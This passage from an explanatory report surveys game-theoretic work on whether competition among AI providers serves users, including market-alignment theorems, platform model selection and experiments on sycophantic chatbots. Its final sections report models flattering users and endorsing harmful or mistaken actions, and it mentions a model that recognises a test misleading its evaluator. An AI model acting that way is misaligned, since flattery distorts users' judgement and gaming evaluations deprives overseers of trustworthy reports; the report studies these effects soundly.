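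Honesty is also stable, in a weak sense. If both models are honest and one provider starts to push drug 1, the doctor switches to the other model and the outcome stays the same. But both providers prefer the bad equilibrium, and nothing would lead them from it to the good one.

Economists found the same divide long before AI assistants existed. *A model of expertise* (2001) considers a decision maker who can consult two perfectly informed but biased experts, one after the other. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study senders with exactly opposed interests, where any gain one makes from the information is a loss to the others. For most such preferences, the senders reveal everything in every equilibrium. Market alignment is less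 demanding in one respect, because providers can share many aims, such as wanting patients to recover, as long as their differences from the user's aims roughly cancel out.

AI developers could plausibly share biases. For instance, they might all want users to spend more time with their assistants or buy a more expensive plan. How similar today's models are is an empirical question.

A shared bias does less damage if providers profit from being chosen. The following calculation is this report's own, not the paper's. Suppose both providers favour drug 1, and the one the doctor chooses also earns a fee f. Let q be the share of patients needing drug 2 for whom the chosen model wrongly recommends drug 1. The doctor gets 1 − 0.5q, and each provider gets 0.7 + 0.1q before the fee. If both models always recommend drug 1, q is 1, the doctor gets 0.5, and the unchosen provider gets 0.8. If that provider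 cuts its own q to 0.9, the doctor switches to its model because she gets 0.55 from it, and the provider gets 0.79 + f. The provider gains if the fee is more than 0.01, and with a smaller fee it can gain by making a smaller cut. The other provider then has the same reason to cut its q a little further. With any positive fee, the providers keep outbidding each other until q reaches 0, because neither can offer the doctor anything better than honest advice.

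This works only if the doctor can judge quality. If she notices only differences of at least five percentage points, the providers can stop outbidding each other once the chosen model is right more than 95% of the time. If she can't tell the models apart, neither provider gains by improving. If she mistakes flattery for quality, the fee gives providers a reason to flatter her.

The fee makes the model more like the real market, where developers compete in large part for subscriptions and usage charges. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses senders who compete for a customer by disclosing how good their own proposals are. Each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. Two providers are enough in the drug example because both can offer the same complete advice.

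Senders' uncertainty about their rivals can have a similar effect. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* by Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), the receiver also picks a single sender, and she gets the full benefit of the senders' information whenever they are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Collina and colleagues attribute this result to a further assumption that any sender might want exactly what the receiver wants, an assumption their own theorem doesn't need.

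### A user who consults every model

The doctor could also question all the models before each decision, but this complicates the proof. What she learns from one model would then depend on what the others have told her, so the effect of one provider becoming honest might depend on which provider it was. The step that adds up the inequalities works only if that effect is the same for every provider.

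Collina and colleagues prove the same bound of V* − 2ε for this setting by also assuming that a perfectly aligned provider could lead the user to exactly the action that is best given everything she and the providers know. This is true, for example, if the provider can hand over all its information. She would then act the same way no matter who had informed her, and the rest of the proof still holds.

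The providers must also respond to each other. The paper shows this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a court where two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so the market is perfectly aligned. Suppose each lawyer acts as if the judge would hear nobody else. The prosecutor declares everyone guilty, since a judge with no other information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. A defendant in that group is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, so the judge is willing to acquit. The judge convicts the other half of the guilty and acquits everyone else, so one verdict in three is wrong. The judge would have made just as many errors by convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer.

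Opposed biases therefore help the user only if each provider expects the user to check its advice against the other's. OpenAI's memo about competitive pressure suggests that AI developers watch each other closely. But they would have to respond on the points where their advice misleads, and they can't tell which points those are from a rival's gain in daily users.

The remaining theorem relaxes the demand for exactness. A perfectly aligned model need only teach the user roughly how good each action is. In return, she has to behave predictably. In every round of conversation she reports her honest estimates, and at the end she picks an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated value). This rule, called quantal response, favours better actions more strongly as λ grows. The proof also assumes that her information and the providers' are substitutes, meaning that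 her own observations are worth less to her once she knows theirs. She then gets at least

best possible result − 2ε − estimation error − ln(number of actions) ÷ λ.

The last term is the loss from choosing partly at random. A larger λ reduces it but magnifies the estimation error, which only more conversation can reduce. Under the paper's formula, a user with just two options would need more than 10²² rounds of conversation to keep her losses, apart from the 2ε, down to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula covers the worst case, and ordinary conversations may do far better, but the guarantee itself has no practical use. The best-AI selection theorem has no such term, which makes it the most useful of the three.

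### Whether real biases offset each other

Commercial rivalry can produce market alignment directly, as it does when every drug company sponsors a model. It could also arise from failed attempts at alignment. Suppose every developer aims at the user's true interests and misses, and the misses are independent and average out to zero. Then a simple average of many models' aims will be close to the user's. Collina and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of models k satisfies

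k > ln(2 × actions × states ÷ δ) ÷ 2ε².

With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that takes 415 models, and the user could still lose up to 0.2. Fewer might be enough if the weights are unequal, since the formula assumes a plain average. The independence requirement is harder to meet, because developers learn methods from one another and train on much of the same text. Adding more models doesn't average out an error they all make.

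The paper's experiments test whether a weighted mixture of imperfect models can match a person better than any one model does. One experiment uses 1,000 moral scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of test cases for machine ethics. To represent the user, the language model GPT-4.1 mini scored each scenario from 0 to 100 under a prompt to judge like an ordinary person relying on gut feeling. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored all the scenarios again under each version. These 100 sets of scores represented 100 misaligned providers. A similar experiment used film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, and took the average rating by real viewers as the user's aims.

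The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 variants available, the best mixture had about 52% less error than the best single variant on ETHICS. On MovieLens the reduction was 75%, or 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. The best mixtures used only about 18 variants on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single variant. This counts against the idea that errors simply cancel, because the plain average should then have done well. The researchers got similar results with variants built around distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

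These reductions don't directly imply a small ε, because the experiments measure mean squared error, an average over scenarios, while the theorem uses the largest error over all relevant outcomes. A mixture could be accurate on average and still far off on the few questions where a provider has most to gain by misleading people. The 100 "providers" were also one model under different prompts and had no commercial interests.

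Another experiment comes closer to real differences of opinion. It uses OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset that pairs people's answers to the Pew Research Center's American surveys with those of nine language models. For each of several survey topics, Collina and colleagues drew 50 respondents at random and looked for the mixture of models that best matched each person. The best mixture consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is evidence about how models answer survey questions, not about their developers' aims. A company can train a model with moderate political opinions and still want its users to buy its cloud services.

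### Whether rivals reach the equilibrium

All three theorems describe equilibria, and a market might never settle into one. Collina and colleagues simulated the best-AI selection game on small tables of payoffs with five or six providers. Two tables were artificial. The third used MovieLens, with providers representing fans of different film genres and a user with the average viewer's tastes. Each provider began with the advice it would give as a monopolist, and the user picked the best offer. The providers then took turns changing their advice whenever that would get them chosen and leave them better off, until none could gain by changing. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium worst for the user.

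She always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in some cases exactly that well, so the bound can't be tightened in general. Her results improved as ε fell and as more providers joined. In most cases, moving from one provider to two brought a significant gain. In the MovieLens game, the turn-taking gave her a better result than the worst equilibrium for about a quarter of the provider groups. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition doesn't always help when market alignment fails.

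The simulated providers reached an equilibrium because the researchers programmed them to look for profitable changes and made the tables small enough to search. Real developers don't know each other's payoffs, and each change to a model can take months. Computer scientists have proved that in the general game with several senders, even finding one sender's best reply is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Firms don't need to solve the hardest cases, but there is little reason to expect them to find the exact equilibrium.

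In a laboratory experiment with people, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) drew one ball from a box of three red and seven blue. A receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly, and a sender earned money if the guess was red. The sender could choose an accurate detector, a noisy one that reported 20% of blue balls as red, or none at all. Theory predicts that a lone sender will choose the noisy detector, because its expected payment is 44, compared with 30 for the accurate one, and most senders did. In another version, a second sender, who wanted the guess to be blue, saw the first sender's detector and signal before choosing a detector. Theory predicts that the first sender will then choose the accurate detector.

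Competition helped the receivers, who got significantly more information and earned more. But the information remained far from complete, and the first senders still preferred the noisy detector. The gain came mostly from having a second source, and less from the first source becoming more honest. The first senders' choice was reasonable, because their rivals and the receivers didn't reliably punish noisy signals, so the noisy detector earned them as much in practice as the accurate one.

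This is a reason for caution about the theorem, because its proof relies entirely on some provider being ready to switch to honesty as soon as it benefits from doing so. If customers respond weakly or late, it may not benefit. However, Wu and Ye's receivers saw both signals every time, whereas a firm that tests several models and signs a contract for the best one puts more pressure on each provider. Most applications on OpenRouter use a single model, which fits the theorem's setting well if their owners compared several before choosing it.

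### Commitment and the ideal user

Collina and colleagues concede that their analysis is highly stylized. The user must make the best possible use of the available models and draw correct conclusions from their responses. In the selection game, she must also know how well each model would serve her across all the cases she is likely to face. A hospital can partly estimate this by testing models on past patients whose outcomes it knows, but an individual with one question about a rash can't.

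Providers have to stick to their conversation rules after the user has evaluated them. Collina and colleagues argue that current technology fits this fairly well, because a model's parameters are expensive to train and stay fixed after release. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They argue that a language model gives its advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify, so its advice should be modeled as "cheap talk", in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and the sender makes no commitment.

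Both descriptions are partly right, because a fixed model follows a fixed rule but the developer can replace the model. A company that tested ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 would have got a much more flattering version the next day. A downloaded open-weight model comes closest to the theorem's assumption, since the developer can't change the copy a user already has. Even a model that follows a fixed rule may mislead an evaluator if it recognizes the test.

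Without commitment, theory predicts that biased advisers will be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by showing language models a number between 0 and 1 and telling them that they would score best if the user overestimated it by a set amount. With a bias of 0.12, an adviser in equilibrium can credibly tell the user only which of two ranges the number lies in. The models instead typically stated the true number plus their bias, and instructions to maximize their own score made almost no difference. On a scale where full disclosure is 1, they conveyed about 0.82 at that bias, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium.

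A user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, while a user who doesn't ends up with an estimate 0.12 too high. The result is encouraging about the models, which seem to behave more honestly than their stated incentives would lead them to. It is weaker evidence about developers, because the bias existed only in the instructions. A company that wanted to sell its own products could train a model to favor them without disclosing it.

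The theorems also assume that the user has a single set of aims. This fits one doctor, and perhaps a hospital, but millions of people with different aims use the same few assistants. Biases that cancel out for one person may add up for another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) addresses this problem by giving each user a separate set of weights.

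## Many users, and platforms that choose models for them

A provider that serves many people with different aims can't always improve its advice for one without affecting the rest. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, published in February 2026 by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi, extends the theorem of Collina and colleagues from one user to many. It proves that competition can serve every user if providers can treat each one differently, but may serve none of them if providers can't.

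### One policy for each user, or one for all

In the personalized game, each provider commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, and a user sees only the rules that apply to her. This is roughly how a chatbot works when it remembers its account holders' past conversations. In the anonymous game, each provider commits to a single public rule for everyone, as with open-weight models and programming interfaces that give the provider no information about the person asking. In both games, each user then picks the one provider that serves her best.

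Providers may now hold different information, so the benchmark V*ᵢ becomes what user i would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what every relevant provider knows. If one medical model has learned from a hospital's records and another from a drug trial, the guarantee covers only the knowledge they share.

The weaker of the paper's two conditions, Weak Market Alignment, requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate pieces, one for each user. Let Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) be how much provider j likes user i's action aᵢ when the true state is y. Then, for every provider j and user i,

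provider j's payoff ≈ λⱼ₁Fⱼ₁(a₁, y) + … + λⱼₙFⱼₙ(aₙ, y) + cⱼ, with an error of at most η,

user i's payoff ≈ w₁ᵢF₁ᵢ(aᵢ, y) + … + wₖᵢFₖᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cᵢ, with an error of at most ε.

The weights λ and w are all nonnegative, and λⱼᵢ is how much provider j cares about user i's action. The second line is the market alignment condition from the previous section, applied to one user at a time. A drug company that earns the same profit on every prescription has a payoff of this form. A company that wants its candidate to win an election doesn't, because one more vote matters only when the count is close.

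Strong Market Alignment requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of the users' own payoffs:

provider j's payoff ≈ λⱼ₁u₁(a₁, y) + … + λⱼₙuₙ(aₙ, y) + cⱼ, with an error of at most ε.

Again, no weight is negative, and every user must have a positive weight with at least one provider. Such a provider can care far more about some users than others, but apart from the error it never gains by making anyone worse off. Few companies fit that description; a drug company that profits when a doctor prescribes its drug to the wrong patient, for example, does not. Either condition needs to hold only for some group of providers in the market, and the other providers can have any goals.

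### Why personalization helps

Under the weak condition, user i gets at least V*ᵢ − 2ε − 2ημᵢ in every equilibrium of the personalized game, where μᵢ is the sum of wⱼᵢ ÷ λⱼᵢ over the providers with a positive weight wⱼᵢ.

The proof applies the single-user argument to each user separately. If one user is doing badly, any provider in the group could offer her the best rule that their common information allows, and she would switch to it. No other user sees the change, so the parts of the provider's payoff that concern other users stay the same. The inequalities then add up as before. The term μᵢ divides by how much the providers care about the user, so when their payoffs split by user only approximately, the guarantee is weakest for users the providers care little about.

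In the anonymous game, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. The paper's counterexample has two providers and two users. For example, suppose two shops each want to order this season's best-selling toy, which is equally likely to be any of 20. A shop gets 1 for ordering the right toy, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for ordering nothing. Both providers know which toy it is. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if shop 1 orders the right toy and 0.75 if shop 2 orders nothing, perhaps because it owns a small stake in shop 1 and a competitor of shop 2. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the shops swapped.

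| Who learns the answer | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shop 1 only | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both shops | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak condition holds exactly, because each shop's payoff is a positive sum of what the two providers want from it. But suppose neither provider's model reveals anything. A shop that guessed would earn 0.05 on average, less than the 0.1 it gets by ordering nothing, so neither shop orders. If provider 1 made its public model informative, both shops would read the same messages and act alike. For each percentage point this added to the chance of an order, provider 1 would gain at most 0.0025 from shop 1 and lose 0.0075 from shop 2. It therefore keeps its model uninformative, provider 2 does the same, and each shop gets 0.1 instead of the 1 it could have had.

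With personalization, silence is no longer stable. Provider 1 can raise its payoff from 0.75 to 1 by privately telling shop 1 the answer. Provider 2 can then raise its own payoff from 0 to 0.25 by telling shop 2. Both shops are then fully informed, and both providers are worse off than if they had kept quiet. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that here the players' failure to cooperate benefits their customers. Similarly, the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that competing firms that can charge each customer a different price may drive their own prices down to cost.

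The theorem shows only that the silent outcome can happen. If both providers published the answer, neither could hide it by going silent alone, so full disclosure is an equilibrium too. But both providers prefer the silent equilibrium, and neither gains by leaving it on its own.

Personalization also needs competition to have good effects. Earlier work on persuasion found that a lone adviser who can speak to each person privately may exploit each one separately. A provider that knows its users well can also flatter each in a different way.

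### Repairing the anonymous market

The strong condition rules out the toy shops' problem, because provider 1 would no longer gain from keeping shop 2 ignorant. If each provider in the group can also disclose everything it knows, full disclosure is the best policy for every user at once. If one user were doing badly, a provider that cared about her could switch to full disclosure. This would help her and hurt nobody, so it would raise the provider's own payoff. In every equilibrium, user i therefore gets at least V*ᵢ − 2ε ÷ λ*ᵢ, where λ*ᵢ is the largest weight that any provider in the group gives her.

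When no single policy is best for everyone, a provider can use the first round of conversation to ask who the user is, then give each kind of user the conversation that suits her best. Users have no reason to lie, because nobody else's conversation would serve them better. This recovers most of the benefits of personalization. The guarantee for each user weakens by the value of that first round multiplied by the ratio of the weight the provider gives everyone else to the weight it gives her, so a user who matters little to every provider could still do badly.

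New clients can disrupt the anonymous market even if it has been working well. Suppose an adviser knows which of two equally likely answers is right. Its only client gets 1 for choosing correctly and ⅔ for abstaining, and the adviser's payoff is half of hers, so it tells her the answer. Then a second client with the same preferences arrives, and the adviser's payoff becomes ¼ if the first client chooses correctly or ⅙ if she abstains, plus ½ if the second client abstains. The adviser now gets ¼ if it discloses the answer and ⅔ if it stays silent, so it stays silent, and the first client's payoff falls from 1 to ⅔ although nothing about her has changed.

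In the personalized game, the original users keep their guarantee no matter who else joins, because a provider can deal with each new user separately. The two-client example has only one adviser, so it doesn't show how often a competitor would prevent the damage.

### The test on survey answers

To test how closely real models meet the two conditions, the researchers returned to OpinionQA, the dataset of survey answers from people and language models. This time, groups of Americans stood in for users, divided in nine ways, including by ideology, religion, income and age. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability it assigned to that answer. The surveys covered gender and health in 2017, and the economy and democracy in 2021.

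As in the earlier test on individuals, weighted combinations of models gave the best match, and adding models improved it. Some groups, such as people who call themselves very conservative, were consistently harder to match. Errors were roughly 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one, but the two are only loosely comparable, because one measures how well models reproduce a group and the other measures how well groups reproduce a model.

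The strong condition's bigger problem is the division by λ*ᵢ. When the researchers split people by ideology and used a single model, 1 ÷ λ*ᵢ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best model and more than 10,000 with the worst. With an error of 0.05 and a factor of 7, a user could lose 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would be nearly worthless. In the personalized game, she would lose at most 0.1 with the same error, because the test defines the models' payoffs so that η is zero. Adding one or two more models cut the factor by orders of magnitude, though for religious groups this took four or five models in total.

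These errors are averages, as in the earlier experiments, so the true guarantees are weaker than they appear. The test also assumes that a provider's payoff splits into separate pieces, which is the part of the weak condition most likely to fail in business.

### What this means for open-weight models

Open-weight models fall on the weaker side of this comparison because a developer that can't change a downloaded copy can't tailor it to anyone. This is uncomfortable, since these models give people the most freedom to inspect and keep what they use, and they come closest to the theorem's assumption of commitment.

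Prompting alone wouldn't solve the toy shops' problem. Shop 1 could tell the model who it is, but shop 2 could type the same words, and no prompt can extract a fact that the developer left out of the training data. Prompting helps when the developer doesn't want to withhold information from anyone and only needs to know what the user wants.

A user can fine-tune a model to remove a bias or add facts of her own. Someone who fine-tunes a model for nurses or Catalan speakers also becomes a kind of provider, whose aims may be much closer to those users' aims than the original developer's are. The theorems need only some providers to meet the conditions, so the thousands of open-weight derivatives might restore much of the personalization that their original developers can't offer. This is a conjecture, because users in the formal game never alter the models they choose. A derivative also can't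 supply knowledge that both the original model and the person fine-tuning it lack.

Openness can also bring benefits that a theory of biased advice does not cover. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a game in which a deployer fine-tunes models from two developers. In one worked example, an unregulated developer restricts openness to defend its position, and a rule requiring full openness raises total welfare (firms' profits plus consumers' gains) from about 60 to 194.

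Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) finds that the same model's accuracy on the same task differs substantially between hosts. More expensive hosts tended to be faster, but the correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that public data on hosts cover cost and speed better than quality, which makes low-quality hosts hard to avoid.

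### When a platform chooses the model

Deployers, such as hosting companies, choose models for other people. A developer that sells through a programming interface may know nothing about the end users, while the deployer often knows a great deal about them and can adapt the model's instructions to each one. But the deployer's own aims also matter.

In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study a market with three layers. Developers supply a fixed set of models, each platform picks one, and each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for people like her. Users who find several platforms equally good split evenly among them. A platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts, weighted by how well its model serves them.

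Platforms may never settle on a stable choice of models. In one of the paper's examples, with three models and three equally large groups of users, model 1 wins more business than model 2, model 2 more than model 3, and model 3 more than model 1, as in rock, paper, scissors. Whichever models two platforms have chosen, one of them gains by switching. An equilibrium exists only if the platforms choose at random with suitable probabilities, and companies don't choose their main suppliers that way.

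A stable outcome, where one exists, depends on more than which model is best on average. Suppose there are two platforms, and half the users are programmers and half are translators. The scores are from the paper, and the occupations are only labels.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Translators | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If only models 1 and 2 exist, the platforms choose different ones. The platform with model 1 attracts the programmers and gets 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. If it switched to model 2 too, the two platforms would split all the users and get about 0.41 each, so it keeps model 1 even though model 2 has the better average. Users get 0.85 on average.

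Now a developer releases model 3, which has the highest average of all. The programmers' platform adopts it and earns 0.455. The translators' platform was earning 0.40 and can earn 0.42 by adopting model 3 too, so it does. Both platforms now offer the same model, and users average 0.84. The programmers have gained 0.01 and the translators have lost 0.03. Models 2 and 3 together would have given users 0.855, but whichever platform offered model 2 would earn more by switching to model 3.

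A slightly different model 3, scoring 0.80 with translators, would have been good for everyone. Both platforms would still have adopted it, and the average would have risen to 0.855. A new model does harm here when it is good enough overall to replace a specialist model but worse than that model for the people who relied on it.

Platforms also converge when one group of users is large enough. Wei and colleagues give a formula for how large, but its threshold is too low. For models 1 and 2, it implies that both platforms would choose model 2 if translators made up a fifth of users, but under the models' payoffs the share would have to be about 54%. The paper's example of an additional platform lowering welfare has a similar problem. In its figures, users get worse service from three models than from two of those three, which is impossible if every user chooses the best one available.

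In the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned an image generator into five variants, each better at certain subjects, such as cats and dogs or ships and trucks. They then simulated platforms competing for six groups of users with different tastes. Adding platforms improved welfare, but never to the best possible level. Adding models increased variety only when they differed enough from the existing ones. The researchers also trained two new models to win over platforms. One replaced the leading model and raised welfare, while the other only came close to the leader and lowered welfare.

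The game leaves out the price of models, and each platform in it offers only one model. A platform that offered both models 2 and 3 would serve programmers and translators. Some real platforms let users choose between models, though GitHub no longer gives its free and student users that choice.

### When better predictions leave users worse off

Even without platforms, users can end up worse off when every provider improves at once. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies providers that each try to predict what a user needs and compete for as many users as possible. The paper's smallest example has three providers. As an illustration, suppose that 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, and that providers can't tell which kind a given user wants.

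If all three providers write brief answers, each gets a third of the market. A provider that switched to detailed answers would get the 40% of users who prefer them, so one switches. Every user can then find the style she wants, even though each provider's style is wrong for at least 40% of users.

Then the providers learn to tell whether a question comes from a phone or a computer, and each device accounts for half the users. Of the computer users, 60% want detail, compared with only 20% of phone users. A provider working alone could now cut its error from 40% to 30%. Under competition, computer users still get both styles. But a provider that offered detail on phones would win only 20% of phone users, less than the third it gets by writing briefly. All three therefore write briefly on phones, and the tenth of all users who want detail on a phone can no longer get it.

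With m equally popular providers, a provider will serve a minority only if it makes up more than 1/m of the people whom the providers can't tell apart. Six providers would therefore solve the problem, since 20% is more than a sixth. Better information does harm when it makes each minority too small for any provider to serve, but it becomes harmless again once the minorities shrink to almost nothing.

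The effect also appeared in simulations with 50,000 photographs, where providers built simple classifiers on the same pretrained network. With five or eight providers, users did better when all the providers built on an old network, AlexNet, than when they all built on the more accurate ResNet50. With three or four providers, users did better with ResNet50.

How far this result applies to AI assistants depends on whether users can say what they want. Someone who prefers detail can ask for it, so one model can serve both users who want detail and users who don't. The result is more worrying for needs that people can't put into a prompt, or for skills that cost a developer money to train, such as competence in a language with few speakers. In those cases, better general models may give every developer a reason to build for the same majority of users.

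### How deployers choose in practice

Platforms in these games compare all the models and switch as soon as it benefits them. Most real deployers are slower. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. Deployers therefore tend to favour their current developer's next model. Even so, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

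Deployers don't seem to choose mainly on price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that passed through OpenRouter, finds that models priced 10% lower get only about 0.5–0.7% more use. This compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show how customers would react if one model became cheaper. But it suggests that developers can win valuable work by making models that do it well. Cheaper open-weight models do much of the high-volume, lower-value work.

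Some deployers let software choose the model. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), OpenRouter's automatic router classifies each request and sends it to the models that customers have used most for such tasks over the past seven days. Other routers estimate each model's performance and cost. Routing by popularity works if customers have compared the models carefully. But if the count includes requests that the router assigned, a model can stay popular because it was popular last week. Popularity also reflects what most customers need, so a translator with different needs would still get the majority's favourite if their request looked like everyone else's.

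## Whether users choose the assistants that serve them well

The theorems on competition assume that a user can tell which model serves her best, as the doctor can in the two-drug example. Sycophancy is a good test of this assumption because people enjoy agreement and may not notice how it harms them.

### What affirmation does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models affirm what their users have done or plan to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human respondents affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster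 in 51% of these. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

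Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such affirmation. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other didn't.

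In the imagined disputes, participants who received support felt 43% and 62% more in the right than those who received criticism, and were 21% and 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the live chats, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

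Participants still rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the AI 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They often called the sycophantic version "objective", "fair" or "honest". Whether its tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how far it swayed their judgement of the conflict. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

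In the imagined disputes, outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so refusing to apologize was plausibly a mistake. Nobody judged who was right in the real conflicts. The experiments also had no group that went without AI, and no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They therefore show that agreement and criticism affect people differently, but not that talking to an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than talking to nobody.

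### From a good rating to a larger market share

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the trait that does the harm also attracts users. The replicator equation shows how much a 13% advantage could matter if it were an advantage in retention. Suppose 10% of the assistants in use are sycophantic, and in every round users keep them 1.13 times as often as the others. After one round their share is

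0.1 × 1.13 ÷ (0.1 × 1.13 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.112.

Each round multiplies the ratio of sycophantic to other assistants by 1.13. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so the two types are equally common once 1.13ⁿ = 9, which gives

n = ln 9 ÷ ln 1.13 ≈ 18 rounds.

Another 18 rounds would bring the sycophantic type to 90%.

But the 13% is a difference in how likely people said they were to return, based on average answers on a seven-point scale straight after the experiment. A rise from 4 to 4.5 on that scale doesn't mean someone is 13% more likely to open the app next month. Where users already keep their assistant 90% of the time, a 13% advantage in retention is impossible, because 1.13 times 90% is about 102%. What people do later also depends on price, habit, which assistant their employer pays for and how the advice turned out. And if a round lasts a month, developers will have replaced most of the models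 before the 18 rounds are over, so the trait will spread only if they carry it into the new ones.

The best evidence about real behaviour comes from OpenAI's trial of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, whose users came back more often. This supports the idea that flattery brings users back, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Whether people want more of it

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk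 to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, which suggests that many of them knew they were not choosing it for better advice. The other 45.4% preferred something else, which leaves room in a market for more than one kind of assistant.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different answer. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger or what tax a household owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning and then, for most decisions, talked it over with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot either behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT or had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

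The extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less popular. Its usefulness rating fell by 0.07 points and its enjoyment rating by 0.03, both on five-point scales. The share of people who wanted the same chatbot again fell by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 65%. This last difference could be chance (p < 0.10), but it is better evidence of demand than a rating, because participants knew that the researchers would act on some of these choices. Under the replicator equation, a difference of this size would reduce a type's share from 10% to about 7% after 18 rounds. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect than either style, raising the same measure by 5.6 points.

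*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to reconcile these results because it compares four levels of sycophancy in one study. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a default version without such instructions. Each of 200 people then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. The accuracy figures below come from a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer.

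| Version | Accuracy after pressure | User satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least, but they didn't like the sycophantic versions significantly more than the default. The default already sided with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in tests where 50% would have been neutral. Participants also didn't talk significantly longer with any version, so the ratings had no visible effect on use. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself.

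Together, the studies suggest that users' approval rises as an assistant becomes more supportive, then levels off or dips. Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues compared assistants in the range where approval is still rising, so users preferred support to criticism or neutrality. Conlon and Schwardmann started near the peak, where more support doesn't increase approval. They suggest that developers may already have found users' "bliss point", the amount of validation users like best.

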